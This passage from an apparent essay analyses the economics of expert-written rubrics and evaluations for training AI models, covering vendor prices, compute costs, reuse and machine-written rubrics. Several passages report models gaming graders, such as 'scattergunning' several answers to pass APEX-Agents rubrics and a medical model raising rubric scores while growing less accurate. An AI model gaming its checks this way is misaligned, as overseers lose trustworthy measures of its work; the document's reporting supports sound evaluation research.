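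Wei and Yao, who were not selling data, reached parts of the same conclusion, though their views are not fully independent because they were colleagues at OpenAI when Yao wrote. Wei equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to build a training environment, and expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Yao says evaluation will matter more than training from now on, and that researchers will need skills closer to a product manager's. Foody makes almost the same comparison, calling evaluations the new product requirements document, the specification engineers build from.

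In his essay, Yao also warns against taking the thesis too literally. About a decade ago, OpenAI tried to solve AI by building environments. It released Gym, a standard collection of games for reinforcement learning, and then two projects that tried to turn the internet and the computer desktop into games. Models learned particular games very well, but they never came close to using a computer, and what they learned in one game didn't help them in another. They lacked the general knowledge that later came from pretraining on text. As Dwarkesh points out, today's models still need that knowledge to start from, so evaluations can be the main barrier only where the model already knows enough to succeed occasionally.

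In the essay, Yao also asks researchers to question how tests work, for instance by having the model deal with a person throughout, and warns against simply writing harder versions of existing tests. A larger supply of rubrics would not meet this aim. A thousand more lease memos, for example, each with one instruction and one grade, would satisfy Foody's demand for relevance but not Yao's demand for realism.

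The weakest part of Foody's premise is the word "any". A model can saturate an evaluation by exploiting the grader, and the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained scored better on its rubrics while its answers became less accurate. Some work may also be impossible to grade with rubrics. Cowen reminded Foody of Immanuel Kant's view that no set of rules can capture taste. Foody replied that people with taste could instead choose between pairs of answers until the model had learned their preferences. That is sensible, but it means going back to ratings, this time from better raters.

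### Are qualified people scarce?

"Scarce" can mean that something is expensive or that a lack of it is holding up everything else. High pay is evidence of the first. Recruiters offer civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Condensed matter physicists can get $170 an hour and software engineers up to $120.

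Rates like these don't necessarily point to a shortage of lawyers. A lawyer who can bill clients several hundred dollars an hour won't write rubrics for $50, however many lawyers there are. Buyers can also afford to pay well. When Cowen asked why Mercor would offer a poet $150 an hour, Foody said that the model then uses what the poet taught it with billions of users. The top rates are also far from typical. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks vendors' public job boards, found Surge AI advertising $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, and Volga Partners advertising $24. The category covers very different jobs, but nobody could hire at $24 if every qualified person were hard to find.

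Plenty of experts also seem to have signed up. 凤凰网 reports Mercor's claim that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, and Depue has heard that the company has a few million experts under contract. If both figures are roughly right, only about one in a hundred of those experts works in a given week, though many may have signed up once and lost interest.

Hiring experts quickly is harder. One founder told Barber and Denain that the large vendors' main selling point is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a big project faster than an AI developer could hire for it. Real shortages are also likely in small specialities. If each skill takes hundreds of experts, as Dwarkesh says, a subject with only a few hundred practitioners could quickly run out of willing ones.

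Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform where people do paid research and data work online, according to PYMNTS. That gives some idea of how far the workforce has shifted towards experts, but without an earlier figure, we can't tell how fast their share has grown. The figure also depends on how Prolific defines an expert, and the platform serves academic researchers as well as AI developers. Even so, 30% is a large share for a site that people might have associated with generalists. Developers and researchers still want ordinary people too, who make up the other 70%.

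### Managing the experts and checking their work

Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main bottleneck is producing more tasks without letting quality slip. One founder of an environment company ranked this first and said that "finding the experts isn't that hard", but managing them and checking what they write is. Another founder said that the difficulty of making enough tasks to the required standard was the only thing limiting the company's revenue.

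A researcher at one of the newer AI labs described the same problem from the buyer's side. The researcher said that people who can oversee this work are hard to find, that contractors need motivation beyond their pay, and that someone has to check that the contractors are who they say they are and aren't using a language model to do the job.

Eighteen people is a small sample, and half of them answered in writing instead of on a call. Many work for firms that sell environments, which have an interest in telling customers that quality is difficult and worth paying for. But the founders were describing a limit on their own sales, and the buyer agreed with them. APEX-Agents and OfficeTown also needed many corrections, even though their builders meant to show those tasks to the public, which suggests that quality is difficult to achieve.

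*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) is one of the few studies to measure directly how hard it is to check remote workers. Weekly ChatGPT users on an online research platform donated their chat histories, which Guntuku matched to their 712,930 submissions. They had used ChatGPT on only 1% of the submissions, and the rate didn't measurably rise over more than three years. But 68% of the workers had used it at least once, and the platform's customers almost always paid for the assisted work, even when the instructions banned AI. Half of that work was fixed-choice answers, which the platform's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover.

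The participants were answering researchers' questions, which usually pays much less than writing rubrics and takes much less time. A lawyer with four hours of drafting ahead may be more tempted to use a model, or may take more pride in the work. Model use probably goes undetected in rubric writing too. A model's rubric can look exactly like a lawyer's, and Mercor relies partly on models to spot contributors who are tired or not trying. A developer who pays an expert's rate for a rubric containing only what the model could already produce gains very little.

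### Knowing which tasks matter

Even a vendor with good lawyers and careful reviewers can produce well-made tasks that nobody needs. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but improve a model's wider abilities less than other tasks do, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Interviewees looked for people with domain knowledge, long experience of what current models can do, and a sense of how customers use those models. One researcher thought the best people for the job were probably those who had already created tests that others adopted.

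Foody expects finding where models go wrong to become the main constraint. In Foody's account, future contributors will need this skill but no technical training in AI, and once they have found a mistake, writing criteria to correct it is fairly easy. For the lease memo, a lawyer might discover that models handle the notice period well but miss that a side letter has changed it. That discovery is worth more than another ten rubrics about notice periods. Such mistakes get harder to find as models improve, which is also why generalist raters became less useful.

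Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* tries to show how much work has no test. It uses a language model to match the 18,797 tasks in the US government's list of 923 occupations to questions from 29 public or Mercor-made tests. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five questions match it. Only 924 tasks, about 5%, meet that threshold, spread over 208 occupations. Tasks with little or no coverage take up 90% of Americans' working hours. Coverage is best in occupations where total pay is large and AI seems likely to be useful. For example, the tests cover lawyers' tasks well but hardly cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks.

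Mercor stands to gain from finding gaps, but it is open about the method's limits. Any incomplete list of tests makes coverage look worse than it is, and Mercor left out tests that models already pass easily and capped the number for each type of job. The map also covers mostly public tests, which is a bigger problem for judging scarcity. AI developers keep most of their training tasks private, so they may have thousands for legal secretaries that Mercor can't count. The map is good evidence that outsiders don't know how well models do most jobs, but it is less clear whether the developers know.

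### Computing power, and what developers spend

By most counts, AI developers spend far more on computing power than on human data. But in a widely read estimate, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang put the cost of data labelling in 2024 at about 3.1 times the cost of compute. The table shows their estimate alongside Barber and Denain's comparison from around January 2026 and a newer total from Depue.

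| Estimate | Human data | Computing power | Data as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang, for 2024 | Revenue of the major labelling companies | Final training runs of leading models released that year | about 310% |
| Barber and Denain, for 2026 | $1 billion, which Anthropic had discussed spending on environments over a year | $19 billion, OpenAI's projected compute for research and development | about 5% |
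| Depue's total for 2026, against the same OpenAI projection | $7 billion a year, paid to all vendors | $19 billion | about 37% |

Most of the disagreement comes from what Zhu and Kang leave out. They count all the revenue of data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, but only the compute used in the final training run of each finished model, such as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B. They acknowledge this, but a final run is a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of research compute in 2024, of which only $500 million went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. If every developer had the same ten-to-one ratio, Zhu and Kang's figure of 310% would fall to about 31%.

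They also give the example of MiniMax-M1, whose final training cost about $500,000 in compute and used around 140,000 samples. Those samples would have cost $14 million if people had labelled them at $100 each, but both the rate and the human labelling are assumptions. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, a position paper, estimates that paying people to write a model's whole training set from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, based on 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. This estimate is part of an argument about what writers deserve, and developers have paid far less.

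Barber and Denain's 5% is probably too low, because it compares one company's possible spending on environments with a larger company's compute and leaves out ratings, demonstrations and work by the developers' own staff. They acknowledge that Anthropic is the smaller company and still expect compute to dwarf spending on environments. The $19 billion for compute matches a forecast in The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, which put training costs at a little over $9 billion for 2025 and up to $19 billion for 2026. By coincidence, The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives the same number for all of OpenAI's research and development in 2025, a wider category than compute.

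Spending on data is growing quickly. In *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Weinberg and Hornstein describe financial documents showing that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. At that pace Mercor would take in about $1.2 billion over the year, well short of the $2 billion that Depue had heard, so Depue's industry total of $7 billion may also be too high. That total excludes what developers spend in-house.

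Depue forecasts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, as developers come to value data as highly as compute. From $7 billion, spending would have to nearly double every year for four years. Spending on compute will also grow. OpenAI alone expects to spend nearly $440 billion on training by the end of the decade, according to a forecast in The Decoder, citing The Information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and thinks the company will need more.

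Companies that sign such contracts are plainly short of computing power too. But a smaller expense can still limit what a developer gets from a larger one. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute per task during reinforcement learning. Their interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 for the task itself. A developer who buys 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each would therefore spend $1 million on the tasks and $2.4 million on training with them. If a tenth of the tasks had broken graders, the developer would waste $240,000 of compute as well as the $100,000 paid for those tasks, and the model might learn to cheat.

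## What is saved by writing an evaluation once and reusing it?

Reusing a good task can save money each time, but a broken one wastes computing power whenever a model attempts it. In the June 2025 essay on the "era of evals", Foody described recurring office work as a variable cost, which a business pays each time somebody does the job. He argued that building an environment or evaluation can "transform that into a one-time fixed cost". The essay gives no figures, and Mercor sells both environments and evaluations.

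An AI developer who reuses an evaluation saves on grading, because a model judge can apply a lawyer's rubric to every lease memo that a model writes in training. An employer also saves on legal work if the trained model can write memos that a lawyer used to write. The saving on grading is easy to calculate, but the employer's saving depends on how often the job comes up and how much a model learns from each task.

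### Grading attempts during training

Suppose that writing a task and its rubric costs F, a human grader charges c for each attempt, and a model judge costs j. Human grading of n attempts costs c × n, while grading with the rubric costs F + j × n. The costs are equal when

n = F / (c − j)

If F is $1,000, c is $20 and j is 2 cents, then the rubric pays for itself after about 50 attempts (n ≈ 50). Barber and Denain's interviewees spoke of 64 or 128 attempts at a single task, so the rubric could recover its cost the first time a model practises on that task.

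A human grade of $20 is realistic for legal work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,069 judgements of AI-written legal documents from practising lawyers and valued their time at about $48,500, or $16 a judgement. About half were rubric scores and the rest were comparisons of two documents, which each took less than half as long. If the same mix of lawyers did both, each rubric score cost at least $21.

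The judge's 2 cents is realistic too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three inexpensive judges on about 5,000 pairs of an answer and a criterion. Their costs work out at roughly 1 to 8 cents for a rubric with 20 criteria. Long documents cost more. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of research reports with around 300 criteria each, the judge cost 27 cents per report. Even at that price, n only rises from 50 to 51. The other two costs matter much more:

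| Cost of writing the task | Break-even if a human grade costs $20 | Break-even if a human grade costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 10 attempts | 40 attempts |
| $1,000 | 50 attempts | 201 attempts |
| $2,000 | 100 attempts | 402 attempts |
| $20,000 | 1,001 attempts | 4,016 attempts |

A developer can use one task for many attempts. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) kept the total amount of training fixed but used smaller and smaller sets of mathematics problems, repeating each problem more often. Repeating them up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 repeats the models began to overfit, learning the particular problems at the expense of new ones. With 64 attempts per repeat, 25 repeats would mean 1,600 attempts. Human grading at $20 per attempt would then cost $32,000, more than the price of even a $20,000 task. The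 number of useful repeats may be lower or higher for rubric tasks than for mathematics problems.

The formula slightly understates the saving, because somebody has to write the instruction and gather the documents even if people do the grading. Human graders would also be too slow. At $125 an hour, $20 pays for just under ten minutes of a lawyer's time, so marking 64 memos would take more than ten hours. Training would have to stop until the marks arrived, or continue with out-of-date attempts.

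Reward models like InstructGPT's could already score answers without new human labels, so a rubric saves little or no money on each grade by comparison. A rubric's advantage is that, unlike ratings, it doesn't go out of date with each new model.

All this assumes that the judge grades as well as a person. On professional questions, *PRBench* found that two of three model judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.60 between these judges and the experts, and 0.59 between pairs of experts. But different judges tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident errors of two specialised judges, which return only a probability for each possible verdict. Ordinary model judges repeated more than 85% of these errors, compared with about half expected by chance.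 A second judge would therefore catch fewer of the first's errors than a developer might hope. A judge may also make the same mistake on all 64 attempts, and training would then reinforce it.

The rubric can also be a poor guide to quality. For each of 30 legal tasks, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels of quality, then checked whether lawyers' judgements put them in the intended order. Comparisons nearly always did, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect, while rubric scores averaged only 0.15. The gap was much smaller for single judgements, at 67% against 54%, and with only three documents per task the correlations are very sensitive to small differences. The quality levels also came from different prompts rather than from better and worse lawyers. Still, model judges showed the same pattern, and 50 cheap grades are of little use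 if the rubric barely separates a good memo from a mediocre one. Comparisons, however, don't give a developer a score for a new memo, so it would have to train a reward model again.

### Doing the work afterwards

In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Foody gave the example of an investment banker who every couple of weeks analyses a data room, the files a company opens to potential buyers. In future, the banker would teach a model once to do this and then use the model as often as necessary, much as a company builds software once.

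Suppose that each analysis takes 3.5 hours, the average time an expert needs for a task in *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), and that each hour costs the bank $100. If the model's attempt costs $7.50 and half an hour of checking costs $50, the bank saves about $290 per analysis. Training might cost $3,400, with $1,000 for one task and $2,400 for the computing power to train on it. If that were enough to teach the model the job, the bank would recover the cost after 12 analyses, in less than six months.

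But one task is very unlikely to be enough. Mercor (2026) reports nearly doubling an open-weight model's score on APEX-Agents with fewer than 1,000 expert tasks, and later using about 2,000. The calculation then becomes:

jobs to break even = number of tasks × (price per task + compute per task) / saving per job

A set of 1,000 tasks costs $3.4 million and breaks even after about 11,700 analyses, which is a year's work for 450 bankers.

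The trained model will also fail some of the time. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, a study from the vendor Surge AI, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on 1,000 tasks in a simulated customer support department. Its pass rate on 150 new tasks of the same kind rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. If the banking model improved by the same 11.4 points, the bank would save $350 on about 11 more jobs in every 100, or $40 per job on average. It would pay for the attempts and the checking with or without the extra training, so those costs cancel out. Breaking even now takes about 85,000 analyses, a year's work for nearly 3,300 bankers.

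Few banks have that many people doing this one job, but an AI developer that sells to all the banks might reach that many. Foody's claim therefore makes more sense for the developer than for the banker, who would wait a very long time for a private set of tasks to pay for itself.

The comparison with software also has a weakness, because software normally does the same thing every time. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) ran models four times on each task in a revised version of Mercor's benchmark. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. Sometimes a model looked up a company's conventions in one attempt but not in the next. Somebody therefore still has to check each analysis, which is a variable cost.

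### How far training carries over

The 85,000 jobs can be of different kinds. If training on banking tasks also improves a model's legal work, legal jobs count towards break-even too.

Training carries over to harder tasks in the same setting. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with three and seven billion parameters, small by current standards, in five simple simulations. After the larger model was trained on only the easier tasks in a simulated online shop, its score on the harder ones rose from 17% to 78%.

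Models improved by 15 to 79 points in the simulation where they had trained, but by only about 3 points on average in the other four. A related skill could carry over. Training on questions that required searching for information raised the larger model's overall shopping score by 18 points, because shopping also requires searching well. But training in a grid world that listed the available moves at every step cut the shopping score from 29% to 10%, because the model had come to rely on the list.

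Two other studies by researchers who weren't selling tasks also found limits to how well training transfers. Tan and colleagues report that training on mathematics problems made models better at other mathematics problems but barely helped with code or science, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that scores in unfamiliar environments fell as scores in the training environment rose.

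In the same study, realism was not the main thing that helped. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared a model for simulated science experiments better than training in a more realistic household did. How much information the model had to sort through and how far ahead it had to plan seemed to matter more. Adding a little irrelevant text to an environment, which costs almost nothing, also made training carry over better. These results weaken vendors' case for charging more for realism.

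The vendors' own results are better. After training in customer support, Surge AI's model gained 7.4 points on an outside test of retail customer service and 6.8 on Toolathlon, a set of long tasks across 32 software applications. In another Surge AI study, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. It gained 15.5 points on new prompts of the same kind, and 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests of following instructions. The training prompts were all single requests, but some of the largest gains came in long conversations, perhaps because the prompts and the conversations both require the model to keep track of many demands at once.

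In Robinson (2026), *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, a model trained on Mercor's law, consulting and finance tasks gained 5.7 to 8.0 points on three outside tests. It improved even in medicine, which wasn't in the training. In one example, the original model left important details out of a diagnostic write-up and the trained model kept them. The trained model's finance score fell slightly despite the finance training, but the drop was within the margin of error.

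Some of the disagreement probably comes from how different the outside tests were. Following one set of instructions is a lot like following another, whereas shopping online has little in common with moving around a grid. The large differences in model size can't be the whole explanation, since Surge AI's instruction-following model was about as small as those of Xi and colleagues. Vendors also choose which results to publish. The instruction-following result comes from a single training run, and neither Surge AI nor Mercor compared its tasks with cheaper ones. The vendors' studies are reasonable evidence that this kind of training can carry over, but they don't show that expert writing is the reason.

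Even weak carry-over could be worthwhile for a developer with enough customers. If a job costs $350, a 3-point improvement saves about $10 per job, which would recover the $3.4 million after roughly 320,000 jobs. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number quickly. But an improvement in a simulation may not produce an equal improvement at work, and this calculation overstates the savings if training on one kind of job makes the model worse at another.

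Because training on one kind of work does little to improve a model at others, developers also have to buy tasks for each kind separately. They can train a model on new tasks without losing much of what it learned from earlier ones. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on shopping and then on a crafting game, its shopping score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%.

### Why reuse favours expensive tasks

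Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, but Barber and Denain report rare prices of around $20,000 for especially complex software work. Environments cost extra. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. If 200 tasks share an environment, the website copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,500, so here too the developer gains by reusing what it has bought. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

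The cost of computing power can justify paying towards the top of the range for a task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, which sells such tasks, estimated that training on one task uses $2,400 of computing power. They expected a typical attempt to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, which would cost $7.50 at the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4 in August 2025. A group of 64 attempts would cost $480, and using the task in five training runs would bring the total to $2,400. They argue that saving a few hundred dollars on the task is therefore a false economy.

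Suppose that half of $200 tasks and nine tenths of $2,000 tasks are sound, meaning that the task is possible and the grader can't be cheated. Both rates are assumed because nobody has published real ones.

| | $200 task | $2,000 task |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the task | $200 | $2,000 |
| Compute over five training runs | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Total | $2,600 | $4,400 |
| Share of tasks that are sound (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
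| Cost per sound task | $5,200 | about $4,890 |

Including compute, a sound task costs about 6% less from the expensive batch, even though the tasks in it cost ten times as much to buy. The cheap batch would be the better buy if 54% of its tasks were sound instead of 50%, or if compute cost less than $2,050 per task. Compute may well cost less than that, because the $2,400 estimate relies on a forecast of longer attempts and on Grok 4's list price, which presumably includes a profit for xAI. At the 100,000 tokens per attempt that Erdil and colleagues were seeing in 2025, the same calculation gives $480. A sound task would then cost $1,360 from the cheap batch and about $2,760 from the expensive one.

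A developer could also look for bad tasks after the first training run and drop them before the other four runs. If it caught every one, the cost would fall to $3,280 per sound task for the cheap batch and about $4,680 for the expensive one, even with compute at $2,400. It is unlikely to catch them all, however. An impossible task is fairly easy to spot because every attempt fails, but a task with a flawed grader can look like a success. A flawed grader can also do more harm than wasting money, because the model may learn to cheat. That risk favours paying for quality, but the table's figures don't include it.

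### Selling something that is easy to copy

An evaluation takes days of expert time to write and seconds to copy. In *Information Rules* (1999), Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian discuss goods with this cost structure, such as newspapers, databases and software. Competition tends to push their prices towards the cost of one more copy, which is almost nothing, so sellers do better to price by what the product is worth to each buyer. A rubric written by a lawyer may be worth far more than the lawyer's time if it could improve a model with millions of users.

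The buyer has trouble working out an evaluation's value in advance. Kenneth Arrow described this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. A developer who reads a prompt and its rubric closely enough to check them could also reproduce them.

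Vendors get around this partly by giving away samples. Mercor published the 480 APEX-Agents tasks, and Surge AI released a test of 75 prompts built the same way as its separate training set of 1,000. Vendors can also train an open-weight model on private tasks and publish the improvement, which gives customers an idea of what the tasks are worth without letting them read any. The vendors' studies of carry-over help sell the tasks as well as serving a scientific purpose, which is another reason to want independent tests.

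A vendor can sell the same tasks to several developers or to just one. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs about four to five times as much. Extra copies cost almost nothing to supply, so a vendor that expected to sell to four or five developers would charge roughly this much for exclusivity. Mercor reportedly counts all five top AI labs as customers, which is consistent with that explanation. But the price could also reflect only two or three expected sales, plus a premium the buyer pays to keep the tasks away from rivals.

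Buying a task exclusively raises its price four to five times, but only roughly doubles the buyer's total cost once compute is included. A task that costs $1,000 when several developers share it would cost $4,000 to $5,000 on an exclusive basis. With $2,400 of compute added, the total rises from $3,400 to between $6,400 and $7,400.

For the industry as a whole, exclusivity loses part of the saving that Foody describes. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti point out in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) that many firms can use the same data at once without using it up, so sharing it has large potential gains. A firm may still hoard its data for fear that a competitor will use it to overtake the firm. If five developers each commission their own exclusive lease rubrics, lawyers do much the same work five times and the industry pays the fixed cost five times.

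### What cuts reuse short

A task can become too easy to be useful for training the best models. In January 2026, the best model Vidgen and colleagues tested on APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks. By September the top score was 68.6%, and Mercor's leaderboard has since shown Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. Some of the increase came from a revision that cut the benchmark to 240 tasks and made them clearer. Even so, the best models' average is now above the roughly 70% pass rate at which a developer might drop a task. A developer who bought similar tasks at the start of the year would have had less than a year to recover their cost by training its best model on them, though weaker models could still learn from them.

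Leaks are a bigger problem for measurement. Anyone can train on the published APEX-Agents tasks, deliberately or because copies end up in text collected from the web, so a high score may show only that a model has seen the answers. Mercor kept the first version of APEX private so it could continue testing models with it. A leaked task also loses value for training, because a model that has memorised the answer passes every time and learns nothing. Selling the same tasks to five developers saves money but creates more opportunities for a leak.

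Graders also need maintenance. In July 2026, Bennett and colleagues found that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers where the task called for one, which they call "scattergunning". The rubrics only checked whether the right answer appeared, so a model doing a banking task could give one valuation using the median and another using the mean, and earn the points if either was right. Mercor withheld or removed the affected scores. Its experts then audited the tasks three times, and its researchers labelled 1,407 rubric verdicts by hand to build a judge that gives such answers zero. Some older models' scores fell by more than 20% under the new judge. It was more accurate overall, but the share of correct answers that it wrongly failed rose from 5.3% to 8.0%.

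Repairs like these add to the fixed cost. If they cost half as much as writing the task, the break-even point in the grading example rises from 50 attempts to 75.

Professional standards also change, and they vary between employers. If a new statute cut the lease's notice period from six months to three, the old rubric would reward bad advice until a lawyer rewrote it. Whether to use the median or the mean in a valuation may depend on the bank. For the revised APEX-Agents tasks, Mercor's experts put such preferences in the emails and spreadsheets that come with each task, so that only one answer would be right. A bank with different conventions would need different files and a different rubric.

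## Can models or recorded work replace the expert who writes the evaluation?

Experts charge for every new rubric and every repair, so developers have good reason to use a model or existing records of work instead. An expert who writes an evaluation decides what counts as a good answer, drafts the criteria, and checks that they work. A model can draft the criteria in seconds, but it is much less clear that it can do the other two tasks.

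### Training on human and machine rubrics

Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* provides the most direct comparison. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, several times on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, changing only the training signal. They then tested each version on 1,000 other conversations, using GPT-4o-mini to grade the responses against the physicians' rubrics.

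| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by supervised fine-tuning | 20.4% |
| A judge's mark out of ten, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's mark out of ten, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from the question and a reference answer | 35.9% |

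The best machine-written rubrics did 1.1 points better than the physicians' own, even though the test also used physicians' rubrics. That lead means little, because the paper also reports 37.2% for what looks like the same set-up, so the result is best read as a tie. Machine-written rubrics made without reference answers did 2.8 points worse than the physicians', but that gap is also uncertain. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without references, the trained model scored 34.2%.

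The model still relied on experts to achieve the tie, because HealthBench's reference answers come from physicians. Gunjal and colleagues treat such answers as a stand-in for expert supervision. When a model turns a doctor's good reply to the patient who is afraid of needles into criteria, the doctor has already decided what the reply should contain. Producing criteria this way still saves work if the answer takes less time to write than a rubric, or if somebody wrote it years ago for a client.

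A single answer is an incomplete record of what an expert wants, though. In *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026), a small model graded physicians' answers to 300 HealthBench questions against physicians' rubrics, and the answers earned about 37% of the available points. Physicians evidently leave out of their answers much of what physicians put in rubrics. A rubric that a model derives from such an answer will omit the same things unless the model adds them from its own knowledge.

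The experiment is also old and narrow. Almost any sensible checklist might help a seven-billion-parameter model, and the scores depend entirely on rubrics. The other Scale AI study showed that a model's rubric scores can rise while its answers become less accurate.

### A gap of 27 points on hard comparisons

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) seems to contradict the tie. The benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded which answer was better. A model judge had to pick the better one, first with a rubric it had written and then with a human rubric. For each human rubric, two annotators wrote separate drafts without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged them.

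Judges were much more accurate with the human rubrics. Accuracy rose from 54.6% to 82.9% with GPT-5.1 as the judge, and from 60.4% to 82.5% with Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as 27%, by which they mean percentage points, and it ranged from 22 to 28 points across seven judges. The relative improvement is much larger. For DeepSeek-v3.2, which went from 57.8% to 84.9%, it was 47%.

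The judges' own rubrics were still better than none. They raised DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy from 38.8% to 57.8%, though GPT-5.1 gained only about three points. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% however many of its own rubrics it sampled, up to 32, but reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from each human rubric.

The machine rubrics mostly checked the wrong things. In one example, a user asks what 120,000 will earn in savings over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The machine rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a figure. Across five ways of generating rubrics, models recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote didn't match any human criterion.

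Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI cite this gap as evidence for expert-written rubrics. But their training study has no run in which a model wrote the rubrics for the same prompts, and they call their comparison with other researchers' results "suggestive rather than controlled".

Several differences explain why the gap is this large here when HealthBench showed a tie. Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. A rubric that fails on these may still do well on ordinary pairs. In training, many of a weak model's 16 attempts at a question differ in obvious ways, and the reward only has to rank them roughly right. The judges in RubricBench also had no reference answers, so the 32.0% row of the table is the right comparison.

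The questions also differed, covering general chat, coding, science, following instructions and safety, so we can infer little about lawyers or doctors from the result. People supplied both the rubrics and the verdicts, so human rubrics may do well partly because annotators share conventions, such as preferring responses that ask a question to ones that make an assumption.

In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data vendor Handshake AI, machine-written rubrics were correct on only 59.8% of RubricBench pairs, even excluding pairs with nearly equal scores. Yet training a nine-billion-parameter model on rubrics from the same method raised its HealthBench score by a relative 20.5%. Here, too, the rubric writer had seen physicians' answers to the health questions, but the result shows that a poor record on hard pairs doesn't rule out useful training.

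Hard pairs will probably matter more as models improve. A better model's attempts at a task are closer in quality and their faults are less obvious, so ranking them becomes more like the task in RubricBench.

### Making machine rubrics better

A model writes a better rubric when it is given expert-written rubrics for similar questions as examples. For each new health question, Dhole searched HealthBench for the 20 most similar ones and gave their physician-written rubrics to the model Qwen3-14B. One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. Without the examples, the model wrote sensible but general criteria, such as recommending a transfer and listing danger signs. It added practical preparations for the journey when it had the examples.

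The model's criteria still missed some of what the physicians had thought of. The physicians took off 10 points for recommending manoeuvres that a woman can't perform on herself while giving birth, whereas the model's criteria included only a general warning against unsafe interventions. Gunjal and colleagues noticed a similar weakness. Leaving out the machine-written criteria about pitfalls didn't change their trained model's score, and they suggest that foreseeing common mistakes often takes human expertise.

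Dhole compared how physicians' answers scored under the machine rubrics and under the physicians' rubrics. The rank correlation was 0.426 when the model had no examples, 0.466 with random examples and 0.545 with examples from similar questions. Fine-tuning the model on the physicians' rubrics gave only 0.457. Searching for examples is therefore effective and needs no fine-tuning, but it works only where experts have already written rubrics for similar questions, so it cannot help with the first rubric in a new speciality.

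Handshake's method builds rubrics from models' behaviour, so it needs no library. GPT-5.1 writes five rubrics for a task, and the program keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The program then has the model write deliberately poor answers and adds criteria for any faults the rubric doesn't cover. Finally, it removes criteria that the weak model meets more often than the strong one, or that an evasive answer could meet.

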